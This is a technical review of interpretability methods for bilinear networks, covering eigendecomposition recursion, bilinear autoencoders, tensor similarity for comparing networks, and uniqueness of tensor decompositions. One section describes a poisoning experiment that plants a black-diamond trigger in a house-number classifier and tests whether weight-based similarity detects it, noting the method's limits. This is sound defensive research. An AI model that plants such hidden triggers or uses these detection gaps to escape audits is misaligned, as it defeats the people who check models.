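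The 16.8 million directions in the last row all lie in a space of 256 dimensions, so they overlap heavily. Writing them down takes over 4 billion numbers, although the three layers have only about 590,000 weights. Gauderis and colleagues warn that nobody can follow all the interactions in an exponentially large diagram, however simple its parts. They expect diagrams to stay manageable, because a theorem guarantees that any efficiently computable function splits into polynomially many parts with few inputs each. But the theorem doesn't show that eigenvectors are the right way to find those parts, since an eigenvector typically involves every input.

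Keeping only a few eigenvectors limits the branching but introduces errors that grow from layer to layer. If a first-layer feature is 10% too large, its square is 21% too large, and the square of that is 46% too large. Gauderis and colleagues argue that an explanation that reconstructs every component also recovers the behaviour of the whole. This holds when the reconstruction is exact, but if each component is only correct to within some tolerance, the error of the whole can be much larger than that tolerance.

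A subtler problem is that the sign of a hidden feature is arbitrary, because replacing v_i by −v_i leaves (v_i · h)² unchanged but reverses the sign of every μ_ij. In (x1² − x2²)², we can conclude only that x1 and x2 oppose each other, not that x1 excites the feature and x2 inhibits it, since an input with only x2 active raises y just as much as one with only x1 active. A constant input can restore the sign. In (h1 + 3)², for example, h1 = 1 gives 16 and h1 = −1 gives 4.

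A feature with a large eigenvalue also isn't necessarily important. The feature contributes λ_i(v_i · h)², so a feature with eigenvalue 100 and typical size 0.01 contributes 0.01, while one with eigenvalue 1 and size 1 contributes 1. A feature may be small because the lower layer barely computes it, which we can see from the weights, or because of the data. For example, a feature that multiplies two pixels stays at zero if no image has both pixels bright, and we can't detect this by analyzing the weights alone.

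Finally, the features depend on the arbitrary scale of the hidden units. Suppose the first layer computes h1 = x1² and h2 = x2², and the second multiplies them. The recursion gives

x1²x2² = ¼(x1² + x2²)² − ¼(x1² − x2²)².

If the first layer outputs 2x1² instead and the second layer halves the product, the function is the same, but the recursion now gives

x1²x2² = ⅛(2x1² + x2²)² − ⅛(2x1² − x2²)².

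Both formulas are correct, and they present different hidden features.

### Remedies

The canonical form removes the dependence on scale. After orthogonalisation, the first step of ODT, every unit direction at a bond computes a feature whose tensor has norm 1. This makes the eigenvalues λ_i comparable, and for a single output the squared norm of the whole tensor is Σ_i λ_i². The Gram matrix at the last layer's input is then Q², so ordering the eigenvectors of Q by its eigenvalues, λ_i², accounts for how strongly the lower layers compute each feature.

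Taking the eigenvectors from Q is still better, because squaring Q discards the signs of its eigenvalues. In the running example, Q becomes diag(2, −2) after orthogonalisation, so Q² is 4I and every direction is an eigenvector of it. With ten outputs, the Gram matrix is the sum of ten such squares. Its eigenvectors give one set of directions for all ten digits, but the individual digits' interaction matrices are usually not diagonal in that basis.

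To stop the branching, all the hidden features of a layer would have to use the same input directions. Joint approximate diagonalisation, a standard technique in signal processing, looks for one orthogonal basis in which a set of matrices is as close to diagonal as possible. It works better the more nearly the matrices commute. It can't help in the running example, because no basis is better than any other. If we rotate the axes by an angle θ, the squared off-diagonal entries add up to 2 sin²2θ for h1 and 2 cos²2θ for h2. Their sum is 2 at every angle, which is half of the two matrices' total squared norm.

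Giving up perpendicularity helps more. The three squares x1², x2² and (x1 + x2)² are enough for both features, because

h1 = x1² − x2² and h2 = (x1 + x2)² − x1² − x2².

Two squares would not be enough to build both h1 and h2. If they were, each square would be a combination ah1 + bh2. The matrix of a square has determinant zero, but the matrix of ah1 + bh2 is [[a, b], [b, −a]], whose determinant, −(a² + b²), is zero only if a and b are both zero, so no nonzero combination is a square. The shared list must therefore have more directions than the input has dimensions. Pearce and colleagues suggest learning such a list for a single layer with sparse dictionary methods, which would describe each output using only a few of many directions, but they haven't tested this.

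They tested a way to choose output directions when none are available. They reshaped a layer's tensor into a matrix with one row per output and took its SVD. In a handwritten-digit classifier, the leading direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one, mainly 5. They did not find the results easier to interpret than those from decomposing each digit separately. In a deep network, this method would give each layer one fixed set of output directions, so the branches would not multiply, but the directions would not depend on what the next layer uses.

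### Can a few eigenvectors be enough?

The recursion would be most practical if two or three eigenvectors per feature were enough. Pearce and colleagues found encouraging results in three language models with 6, 12 and 16 layers. In each, they studied the bilinear layer about two thirds of the way up, using output features from sparse autoencoders. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activation, and two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75 for most features.

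These correlations cover only inputs on which the feature was active, and they ignore errors of scale, which a later layer would square. The result also depends on good output directions. When the researchers trained an autoencoder 16 times longer, the mean correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. In the recursion, the output directions would come from the eigenvectors of the layer above, which may not have such simple interaction matrices.

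Although these models are deep, every eigendecomposition in the paper and its appendices covers a single layer. None of the main papers on bilinear networks reports running the full recursion on a trained model.

### Digits in the house-number network

The closest attempt is by Dooms and colleagues, who wanted digit features from their three-layer SVHN classifier. They noted that they couldn't simply reuse the single-layer method. They decomposed only the last layer, separately for each digit, and traced its eigenvectors back to the image through the linear part of the first two layers.

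If g is the input to one of these layers, with g_0 = 1, and F is its symmetrised core, the linear part of output k is 2Σ_m F_k0m g_m, where m runs over the other inputs. This is an ordinary matrix multiplication. Passing an eigenvector back through two such matrices and the embedding produces a single pattern p_i in the image, and the score for a digit becomes approximately

Σ_i λ_i (c_i + p_i · x)²,

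where c_i collects the constants. There is one pattern per eigenvector, with no branching.

For this network, the shortcut is also better than the full recursion would have been. A layer that passes on a linear feature p · x, with p of length 1, computes it as 1 · (p · x), and the eigendecomposition of that product is

p · x = ¼(1 + p · x)² − ¼(1 − p · x)².

One linear feature has become two squares, and three such layers would turn it into eight. Dropping either square would leave a quadratic function instead of a linear one. When applying the recursion to a network with biases or skip connections, it is therefore better to set aside the constant and linear parts of each feature and decompose only the rest.

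The first positive eigenvector of a digit often resembled a typical example of it, and the second often resembled its most prominent stroke. Negative eigenvectors tended to show a stroke that would turn the digit into another one. For 5, the stroke closed the top part, making the digit look like a 9. If c_i is small, reversing the contrast of the image hardly changes a pattern's contribution, which suits this dataset.

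Dooms and colleagues then used the features to explain how the model classified a 3 that looked much like a 9. The largest positive contribution came from a feature for 9, but many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9 to slightly below the score for 3. Pearce and colleagues saw something similar in a single-layer model. A badly drawn 5 matched the positive eigenvectors of 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the model classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors suppressed 5 the least. In both cases, the leading positive eigenvectors alone would not have explained the answer.

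For SVHN, the paper describes each contribution as the eigenvalue times the inner product of feature and image, and doesn't mention squaring the inner product. Without the square, the sign of each contribution would be arbitrary. The paper also doesn't report how closely the contributions add up to the network's actual scores, and they may not match because the tracing is only approximate.

A causal test would be more convincing. Pearce and colleagues ran one on their single-layer digit model by adding patterns to the images. The eigenvectors of different digits overlap, so they used the pseudoinverse of a set of ten eigenvectors to build patterns that each activate only one of the ten. Adding the patterns for the digit 3 lowered the model's accuracy much more than adding the same pixels in random order, and made it misclassify more images as 3s. Nobody has reported such a test for features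 traced through several layers.

### Bilinear autoencoders

A different approach is to replace eigenvectors with units that are quadratic from the start. A sparse autoencoder describes a vector of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. A bilinear autoencoder instead approximates the matrix of products xxᵀ by a sum of learned symmetric matrices,

xxᵀ ≈ Σ_i z_i W_i, where z_i = xᵀW_i x.

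Each z_i, called a latent, is the output of a bilinear layer. For 1,024 activations, xxᵀ has about a million entries, but training never needs to write them out. The squared error is

Σ_ij z_i z_j ⟨W_i, W_j⟩ − 2Σ_i z_i² + ‖x‖⁴,

and the inner products ⟨W_i, W_j⟩ come from the factored weights, as in the first step of the Gram recursion.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* compares three kinds of latent. An atomic latent squares a single direction. A composite latent is a sparse combination of squares from a shared list of directions, which is the kind of dictionary the running example needed. A quadratic latent has no sparsity restriction. In the experiments, 8,192 composite latents shared 16,384 directions, each latent using about 16 on average. On activations from the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 language model, quadratic latents had the lowest reconstruction error,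 followed by composite and then atomic ones.

Five dimensions captured most composite latents well, but unrestricted latents usually had full rank. Simple units emerged only when training required them, so a recursion that relies on finding a few dominant eigenvectors at every step may fail.

Composite latents can represent groups of related activations that a single direction would split up. One latent is positive for "for instance" and "for example", and negative for "for" in other contexts. The earlier paper, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, found a latent that arranges the first digits of years in a circle. The paper shows the most interesting of about 50 candidates examined. Roughly half of the 50 had some nonlinear structure.

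The 2026 paper also claims that atomic latents are exponentially more selective than linear ones. Its theorem is correct, but the selectivity comes from the choice of threshold. The theorem compares how often (w · x)² and w · x exceed the same threshold τ, for random vectors of length 1. The squared latent exceeds τ only when w · x is above √τ or below −√τ, and √τ is a stricter threshold than τ when τ is less than 1. If the linear latent also gets the threshold √τ, the squared one is active twice as often as the linear one.

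For composition, these latents have a useful property. Each output of a bias-free bilinear layer is a linear function of xxᵀ, so

xᵀQx ≈ Σ_i z_i ⟨Q, W_i⟩.

The weights alone determine how much each latent of the layer's input contributes to each output, without cross terms. The error is at most ‖Q‖ times the norm of the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Cross terms return one layer later, because a latent of the next layer is quadratic in that layer's input and therefore in the z_i. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* lists linear maps between the latents of stacked autoencoders as future work, but doesn't explain how to handle these cross terms.

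The sign problem also remains, because x and −x give the same xxᵀ. This is harmless before a bilinear layer without biases, which gives the same output for both, but a skip connection passes on x itself. Training the autoencoder also requires activations from real inputs, so the choice of units depends on data, even though the weights then describe each unit completely. So far the method has mostly described what Qwen models represent, not how they compute it, because their layers are not bilinear. Both papers leave to future work whether changing a latent changes the model's behaviour as expected.

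## Can two deep networks be compared from their weights alone?

The features a decomposition finds depend on choices such as the basis at each bond or how an autoencoder is trained. Sometimes we only need to know whether two whole networks compute the same thing, for example to check what further training changed.

Comparing two networks weight by weight doesn't show how similar their functions are. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) tracked three networks trained from different random starting weights. Their weights kept moving apart, but their outputs changed in much the same way until late in training. Comparing activations can also mislead. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed two-layer linear networks and found that two networks can have similar activations but different functions, or the same function but different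 activations. Comparing outputs on a dataset avoids both problems, but misses any difference that doesn't appear on that data.

In May 2026, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues proposed comparing the polynomials themselves. Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine between the tensors A and B of two networks:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖‖B‖).

The cosine similarity between two networks' tensors ranges from −1 to 1. Three runs of the Gram recursion compute the inner product and the two norms from the weights, so the method needs no data. The networks must have the same inputs, outputs and tree shape, but their hidden widths may differ.

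Symmetrisation is essential here. Swapping the two factors of h1 = (x1 − x2)(x1 + x2) leaves the function unchanged but transposes its coefficient matrix from [[1, 1], [−1, −1]] to [[1, −1], [1, −1]]. The inner product of these two matrices is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so without symmetrisation the unit would score 0 against itself instead of 1.

Two networks with a high score can still differ. If we rescale one tensor to fit the other as closely as possible, the remaining difference is √(1 − s²) of the other's norm, where s is the score. At s = 0.99 this is 14%, which could be enough for a backdoor.

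One can also compare parts of the networks. A slice similarity uses only the coefficients for one output, such as the score for the digit 9. A difference similarity subtracts one checkpoint's tensor from another's to isolate what changed between them, then compares the result with a third network.

### What the score means for outputs

The cosine has a precise meaning if the inputs are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose A and B are fully symmetric tensors of degree n. The average product of their outputs is a sum over pairs of entries, one from A and one from B, where each pair's product is multiplied by the average of a product of 2n inputs. Isserlis' theorem gives that average as a sum over every way to pair up the 2n inputs. A pairing contributes 1 if both members of every pair are the same input, and 0 otherwise.

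Some pairs join an index of A to an index of B, as in the ordinary inner product. Others join two indices of the same tensor, which takes a trace. If A has m such internal pairs, B must have m as well. Write τ^m A for the tensor after m traces. Then

average of A(x)·B(x) = Σ_m c_m ⟨τ^m A, τ^m B⟩,

where c_m = [n! / ((2m)!(n − 2m)!)]² · [(2m − 1)!!]² · (n − 2m)!.

The first bracket counts the ways to choose 2m of A's indices for internal pairs. The second counts the ways to pair them, where (2m − 1)!! means 1·3·5…(2m − 1). Both are squared because the same choices apply to B. The last factor counts the ways to match the remaining indices of A with those of B.

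For a single bilinear layer without biases, n is 2 and the formula for each output reduces to

2⟨A, B⟩ + tr(A)tr(B).

The outputs x1² and x2² have matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1). Over standard Gaussian inputs, their average product is 2·0 + 1·1 = 1, and each one's average square is 2·1 + 1·1 = 3. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the name "Gaussian metric" for the cosine computed with these averages instead of the plain inner products. It gives ⅓ for this pair, while plain tensor similarity gives 0.

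The two scores differ because both outputs are always positive, with an average of 1. Subtracting the averages removes the trace term and leaves only 2⟨A, B⟩. For one bias-free layer with one output, plain tensor similarity therefore equals the correlation between the two networks' outputs on Gaussian inputs.

At higher degrees, plain tensor similarity tracks agreement on Gaussian inputs less closely. One author has described it as a very tight approximation, but this depends on the traces being small. At degree 4, the coefficients c_0, c_1 and c_2 are 24, 72 and 9. When x1²x2² is compared with itself, the three weighted terms are 4, 4 and 1, so the plain inner product contributes only 4 of the total 9.

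For fully symmetric tensors, the Gaussian metric and symmetrisation give a score of 1 to exactly the same pairs of networks, because a polynomial whose average square on Gaussian inputs is zero must be zero everywhere. The two measures differ only in the scores they give to other pairs. The paper therefore incorrectly describes the Gaussian metric as a stricter test of equivalence for these tensors.

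### The guarantee fails for deep networks

For one layer, the score is 1 exactly when the two functions are equal up to a positive factor. This is because symmetrised tensors correspond one to one with polynomials and, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, only proportional tensors have a cosine of 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues make this argument and extend the guarantee to deep networks, but there they symmetrise only layer by layer.

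The guarantee now holds in only one direction. Proportional layerwise tensors give proportional functions, but proportional functions can have layerwise tensors that aren't proportional. For example, the earlier pair (x1²)(x2²) and (x1x2)² compute the same function but score 0.

The score can even be negative. Here are three two-layer networks for the running example, x1⁴ − 6x1²x2² + x2⁴:

- **P:** (x1² − x2²)² − (2x1x2)²
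- **Q:** (x1² + x2²)² − 2(2x1x2)²
- **R:** (x1²)² − 6(x1²)(x2²) + (x2²)²

P scores 0.63 against both Q and R, and Q scores −0.2 against R. The negative score would imply that Q and R weakly oppose each other, but their outputs are identical.

One might hope that such cases disappear after a small change to the weights. These don't. To find every network with two hidden features that computes this polynomial, build a share α of the term −6x1²x2² from (x1²)(x2²) and the rest from (x1x2)². The second layer is then a quadratic form in x1², x1x2 and x2², with the matrix

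[[1, 0, −3α], [0, −6(1 − α), 0], [−3α, 0, 1]].

Two features are enough only if the determinant, −6(1 − α)(1 − 9α²), is zero. The solutions α = ⅓, −⅓ and 1 give P, Q and R. A slightly different polynomial gives a slightly different cubic equation, which still has three real solutions. The ambiguity therefore affects a set of weights with positive volume.

Usevich and colleagues prove a related result for networks that raise hidden units to fixed powers. If no layer is wider than the one before, then under mild conditions, for almost all weights, only finitely many essentially different networks compute the same function. The result doesn't cover this example, because with a single output the last power must be at least 3. Even if it did, it would allow three networks. It is unclear how common such alternatives are in wide trained networks.

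The pairing formula has the same limitation, because it treats all pairings with the same number of internal pairs as equal, which is valid only if the tensors are fully symmetric. For the layerwise tensors of (x1²)(x2²) and (x1x2)², it gives average squares of 57 and 6 and an average product of 0, but all three should be 9. Adding up the pairings one by one would give the right answer, but there are 105 of them at degree 4 and about 2 million at degree 8. Many of them also join different branches of the tree, which destroys the structure that makes the Gram recursion fast.

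A much simpler test for exact equality is to run both networks on one random Gaussian input. Two different polynomials agree only on a set of zero volume, so this reveals any difference with probability one, apart from rounding errors. The abstract's claim that tensor similarity turns the comparison of networks into "a solved algebraic problem" is too strong for deep networks, and exact equality was already easy to test. Tensor similarity adds a graded score that one can split by output.

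### Experiments with one bilinear layer

The paper's vision and arithmetic models each have a single bilinear layer, so the problem with layerwise symmetrisation doesn't arise in them.

The first experiment studied catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an ability after its training data stops covering it. The researchers trained a classifier with 256 hidden units on about 73,000 greyscale images of house numbers from SVHN. They began with the digits 0 to 4, then added the others one at a time. In later stages they removed the 9s from the training data and put them back, and in a control stage they continued training on unchanged data. Each stage lasted 20 passes over the data and reached 83% to 85% validation accuracy.

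Tensor similarity separated the checkpoints that had learned 9 from the rest. The slice for 9 separated them more clearly. It grouped the model that had forgotten 9 with the models that had never been trained on it, and all of these were orthogonal to the models that could recognize it. The slices for the other digits also changed in line with the training data. This is good evidence that slices can locate a change, since the researchers knew in advance which output should change and when.

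The cosine between the raw weight matrices showed a much weaker pattern, as did CKA (centred kernel alignment) on the output scores. CKA measures whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. It is a weak baseline here because it ignores rotations of the output space, so a network that swapped its scores for 4 and 9 would still have a CKA of 1 with the original. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) distinguishes functional measures, which compare outputs with respect to the task, from representational ones, which compare activations. CKA's inventors designed it for representations, and a direct comparison of the scores would have been a stronger baseline.

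The team also trained a second model with a different random seed and different images, and took the difference between its checkpoints from before and after it learned to recognise 9s. The first model's similarity to this difference fell when that model forgot 9s and recovered when it relearned them. The difference therefore captured something about recognising 9s that the two models shared.

The second experiment used addition modulo 113, a standard task for studying grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later generalises. The input is a list of 226 numbers, with one 1 among the first 113 to mark a and another among the rest to mark b. The model trained on 60% of the 12,769 pairs for 100,000 steps. Tensor similarity divided the checkpoints into three blocks, which matched the initial state, memorisation and the final solution. A bilinear layer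 suits this task because networks often solve it with waves, and the identity

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

needs only products of a function of a and a function of b.

Gaussian inputs are a strange choice for this model. In each output's interaction matrix, 25,312 of the 51,076 entries pair two different values of a, or two of b. A real input has only one value of each, so nearly half of the entries can change the score without affecting any real answer. The appendix also describes the model as "with" biases and normalisation layers, but normalisation would stop the function from being a polynomial, so "with" may be a misprint for "without".

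### Finding a hidden trigger

The third experiment is closest to a safety application. The researchers fine-tuned a trained SVHN classifier with some poisoned images, which had a black diamond in the top right corner and the label 9. The backdoor worked on 96% of images with the diamond. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 85% in training and 81% in testing, so ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

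To measure how well each method detected the change, they took the average similarity between checkpoints from the same side of the poisoning and subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints from opposite sides:

| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| **Outputs on clean images** | 0.09 |
| **Raw weight matrices** | 0.15 |
| **Tensor similarity** | 0.24 |
| **Tensor similarity, slice for 9** | 0.43 |
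| **Outputs on poisoned images** | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on poisoned images worked best but requires knowing the trigger. Without the trigger, tensor similarity did better than either alternative. Its advantage over comparing raw weights is modest, and these separations aren't adjusted for how much each measure varies between checkpoints for other reasons.

The figure of 0.43 also depends on knowing which class the backdoor targets. Someone who didn't know this could compute all ten slices and look for the largest change. One of the authors mentions that the slice for the digit 4 changed too, and suspects this is because a 4 looks like a 9.

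A bigger practical obstacle is that the method needs a checkpoint from before the poisoning. It also detects any change in function, harmless or not. Learning to recognise real 9s produced the same kind of block pattern in the forgetting experiment. An auditor who found a separation of 0.24 could conclude that the model had changed, but not that someone had planted a backdoor.

### A two-layer language model

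The only deep network in the experiments is the small language model mentioned earlier, which has two layers of bilinear attention and 2.9 million parameters. Training it on about 3.9 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, took five hours on one A10 graphics processor. The researchers saved 101 checkpoints, spaced more closely early in training, and compared them using five measures. Two used activations and output scores on real text, a third used output scores on Gaussian inputs, and the other two were the cosine of the raw weights and tensor similarity.

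They also tracked how well the model predicted the last token of common n-grams (short token sequences), relative to its performance on validation text. This score kept changing through most of training. Tensor similarity showed several blocks of checkpoints with sharp transitions between them, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

The paper takes this as a sign that tensor similarity is more sensitive. But tensor similarity is supposed to approximate how similarly the networks behave on Gaussian inputs. If the outputs on those inputs hardly change but the tensor score does, tensor similarity and output similarity measure different things in this model.

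The tensor score and the sampled outputs may disagree for several reasons. The tensor score leaves out the trace terms. It also relies on layerwise symmetrisation, so a checkpoint could score as different only because it builds the same products in another order. The sampled estimate could also be inaccurate. Two of these attention layers give a polynomial of degree 25, whose average square may depend mostly on rare, very large inputs that a sample misses.

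A direct check would be to test whether checkpoints on either side of a transition behave differently on some set of inputs. The paper does not explore what the differences correspond to. The experiment shows that the method runs on a small transformer, which is useful, but it does not yet show that the transitions are changes in function.

### Are Gaussian inputs the right ones?

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that a network may reorganise how it works without changing its predictions on the data, and that claims about mechanisms should also hold for inputs outside the data. The opposing view is that a network's behaviour matters only on inputs it might receive.

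The paper's appendix tests how much the input distribution matters. The researchers trained one-layer bilinear networks to find the second-highest of four numbers, using nine input distributions and five random seeds for each. They compared pairs of checkpoints by tensor similarity and by the cosine similarity of their outputs on the same distribution. The correlation between the two measures exceeded 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions, including uniform, two-peaked and correlated inputs.

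The exception, with a correlation of 0.61, was a distribution in which the last number was always −10 and so was almost never the second-highest. The paper explains that many weights then had little effect on the result. The size of the input probably matters too, because the coefficient of the last number's square is multiplied by 100 on every input but counts no more than any other coefficient in the tensor norm.

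This test is encouraging for small, single-layer models, but it doesn't cover deeper models or realistic data. Most of the networks were also poor at the task. A bias-free bilinear layer gives the same answer for x and −x, even though their second-highest numbers are in different positions. The layer can therefore be right at most half the time on a symmetric distribution, and accuracy was about 50% or lower on six of the nine distributions.

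Real inputs often resemble the exception more than the other eight. Many pixels in image datasets barely vary, and each position in a text holds exactly one token. For language models, the choice of inputs can change even the broad pattern of similarity between layers. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared layers by which inputs each one places close together. On web text, layers at similar depths in different models matched best. On random strings of letters and digits, this pattern vanished, and early and late layers all resembled one another while the middle layers differed between models.

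A reader of the authors' online summary raised a similar concern, that most of the measured difference between two language models might come from their behaviour on random strings. One of the authors replied that this is an advantage. Including random strings may help find behaviour that ordinary text never triggers, but much of the tensor doesn't correspond to any string. As in the addition task, some entries multiply two different tokens at the same position.

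The author also suggested using the covariance of a dataset in the metric. This is easy, because the Gram recursion can start from the data's covariance matrix instead of the identity. For one bias-free layer with one output, the score then equals the correlation between the networks' outputs on zero-mean Gaussian inputs with the same covariance as the data. In images, where neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, this would give more weight to smooth patterns and less to noise. It would not fix the problem with the one-token rule, because a covariance matrix can't encode that two tokens never share a position. Deep networks would also still need full symmetrisation.

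## When is a decomposition unique enough to identify features?

Two networks may compute the same function using different parts. Before calling a network's parts its features, we need to know whether other parts would produce the same function.

A matrix factorization is never unique. If M = ABᵀ, then M is a sum of r outer products, each of a column of A with the matching column of B. Because of the gauge freedom at the bond between A and B, infinitely many other pairs of factors give the same M. Statisticians call this the rotation problem, because the change of basis at the bond can be a rotation. For example, the 2-by-2 identity matrix is the sum of the outer products of (1, 0) and (0, 1) with themselves, but any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors gives the same sum.

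A third index removes most of this freedom. A third-order tensor with r terms is a stack of matrices T_k = A diag(c_1k, …, c_rk) Bᵀ, which all share A and B but weight the terms differently. If A and B are invertible, then

T_1T_2⁻¹ = A diag(c_11/c_12, …, c_r1/c_r2) A⁻¹.

The columns of A are eigenvectors of this matrix, so they are unique up to order and scale if the ratios all differ.

### Kruskal's theorem

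Joseph Kruskal proved the best-known uniqueness condition in 1977. It uses the k-rank of a set of vectors, which is the largest k such that every k of them are linearly independent. For the ordinary rank, only some k of them need to be independent. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have k-rank 2. Replacing (1, 1) with (2, 0) lowers the k-rank to 1, although the rank is still 2.

Let a tensor be the sum of r outer products of three vectors each, and let k_1, k_2 and k_3 be the k-ranks of the three sets of vectors. If

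k_1 + k_2 + k_3 ≥ 2r + 2,

then the tensor has rank r, and the decomposition is unique up to the order of the terms and the scale of the vectors within each term.

The running example's original weights just meet this condition. The columns of D, the rows of L and the rows of R are each a pair of independent vectors, so each set has k-rank 2, and 2 + 2 + 2 = 2·2 + 2. We can check the result directly by adding α times the first coefficient matrix to β times the second, which gives [[α, α + 2β], [−α, −α]]. Its determinant is 2αβ, so the only rank-1 combinations are multiples of the original two matrices.

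The condition is sufficient but, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) notes, not necessary. It is also fragile, because two hidden units with proportional columns in D reduce the k-rank of D to 1, whatever the other columns are. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) relaxes the k-rank requirement to one on ordinary ranks. For noisy weights, *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (2013) proves a robust version, in which decompositions that approximately fit the tensor must have approximately the same terms.

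### Beyond Kruskal's range

Typical vectors in n dimensions have the largest possible k-rank, so for an n-by-n-by-n tensor Kruskal's condition allows up to (3n − 2)/2 terms. Decompositions with many more terms can also be unique. Each term has 3n − 2 free parameters and the tensor has n³ entries, which limits uniqueness to about n³/(3n − 2) terms. *An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors* (Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven, 2014) recounts proofs by Volker Strassen and later authors that almost all decompositions with up to n³/(3n − 2) − n terms are unique. Uniqueness for all weights except a set of zero volume is called generic uniqueness.

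| Largest number of terms | n = 8 | n = 24 | n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kruskal's condition** | 11 | 35 | 767 |
| **Proved for almost all weights** | 15 | 173 | 86,983 |
| **Upper limit** | 23 | 197 | 87,495 |

Chiantini and colleagues also used a computer to check tensors with up to 15,000 entries. They found generic uniqueness up to the limit, with a few exceptions, such as 4-by-4-by-4 tensors of rank 6. These results are for complex numbers, but Flores, Usevich and Brie (2025) note in *Coupled tensor models for probability mass function estimation* that they also hold for real numbers.

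The language-model layer mentioned earlier has 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units. That is far too many hidden units for Kruskal's condition but well within the range of the generic uniqueness result, so for almost all weights, the layer's tensor A determines L, R and D up to order and scale.

Even if a decomposition is unique for "almost all" weights, its uniqueness can be of little practical use for some of them. Chiantini and colleagues point out that a slight change makes a non-unique decomposition unique. A unique decomposition may also be very close to a non-unique one, and then a small change in the tensor can produce very different terms.

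### What the function leaves open

A more serious problem is that the function doesn't determine A, only its symmetric part. In the running example, the outputs are h1 = x1² − x2² and h2 = 2x1x2. A different layer could use the hidden units

h1 + h2 = (x1 + (1 + √2)x2)(x1 + (1 − √2)x2)

h1 − h2 = (x1 − (1 + √2)x2)(x1 − (1 − √2)x2)

and recover h1 and h2 as half their sum and half their difference. Any two independent combinations of h1 and h2 would work, because the matrix of every nonzero combination has a negative determinant, as shown earlier, and the combination therefore factors into two real linear functions. Kruskal's theorem correctly shows that the original tensor has only one decomposition, yet infinitely many sets of hidden units compute the same function.

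Applying Kruskal's theorem to the symmetrised tensor doesn't help. Let p and q be a hidden unit's rows in L and R, and set a = (p + q)/2 and b = (p − q)/2. Then

(p·x)(q·x) = (a·x)² − (b·x)²,

so r hidden units become 2r squares, and each column of D appears twice, once with a minus sign. The k-rank of these columns is 1. The other two k-ranks are at most 2r each, for a total of at most 4r + 1, whereas the condition for 2r terms requires 4r + 2. It therefore fails for every layer of this kind, whatever its width.

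The squares really are ambiguous. Writing a and b for the numbers a·x and b·x, we have

a² − b² = (a cosh t + b sinh t)² − (a sinh t + b cosh t)²

for every t. With cosh t = 5/4 and sinh t = 3/4, for instance,

x1² − x2² = ((5x1 + 3x2)/4)² − ((3x1 + 5x2)/4)².

By contrast, the factors of the product change only in scale. Changing t multiplies a + b by e^t and a − b by e^(−t), so here x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 become 2(x1 + x2) and ½(x1 − x2). Since polynomials factor uniquely, a unit's quadratic determines its two linear functions up to scale and order. This suggests treating each product as a single piece instead of splitting it into squares.

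### Block-term decomposition

The block-term decomposition, which De Lathauwer introduced in 2008, is a suitable tool. Each term is the outer product of a vector and a matrix of limited rank, rather than of three vectors. For a bilinear layer, the vector is a unit's column of D and the matrix is ½(pqᵀ + qpᵀ), which has rank 2 unless p and q are proportional.

Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*, restate the main conditions. In the simplest case, the decomposition is unique if no two columns of D are proportional and all 2r rows of L and R are linearly independent. An eigenvector calculation then finds the terms. Take the hidden units x1x2 and x3x4 and the outputs

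y1 = x1x2 + x3x4 and y2 = x1x2 + 2x3x4.

If Q_1 and Q_2 are their interaction matrices, Q_1Q_2⁻¹ = diag(1, 1, ½, ½). Each eigenvalue is the ratio of one unit's weights in the two outputs, and its eigenvectors span the plane of that unit's p and q. With y1 alone there would be no ratio to compare, and the units could change, since

x1x2 + x3x4 = (x1 + x3)x2 + x3(x4 − x2).

A single output therefore can't identify two or more hidden units.

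This condition requires at least two inputs per hidden unit. Another theorem allows more units, using a version of the k-rank that counts units instead of vectors. Let k′ be the largest number such that the rows of L and R for any k′ units are linearly independent. The decomposition is unique if the columns of D are linearly independent and k′ ≥ r/2 + 1. With typical weights, an even number d of inputs, and at least as many outputs as hidden units, this allows up to d − 2 hidden units. For 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the limit is 510.

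Domanov and De Lathauwer also prove generic uniqueness for up to (d − 2)² units, again with at least as many outputs as units. But their theorem is for general matrices, and symmetric matrices are a set of zero volume among these, so they could all be exceptions.

A similar argument for symmetric matrices fills this gap. If the columns of D are independent, the outputs' interaction matrices span the same space as the units' matrices. The decomposition is then unique if that space contains no other matrices of rank 2 or less, apart from multiples of the units' own. Symmetric matrices of rank at most 2 form a set of dimension 2d − 1 in a space of dimension d(d + 1)/2. By the generalised trisecant lemma, a standard result in algebraic geometry, the span of r typical members contains no others if r is at most the difference,

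d(d + 1)/2 − (2d − 1) = (d − 1)(d − 2)/2.

For d = 512 this is 130,305, so the number of outputs sets the limit. For d = 2 it is zero, because every 2-by-2 matrix has rank at most 2. This is why the running example is ambiguous.

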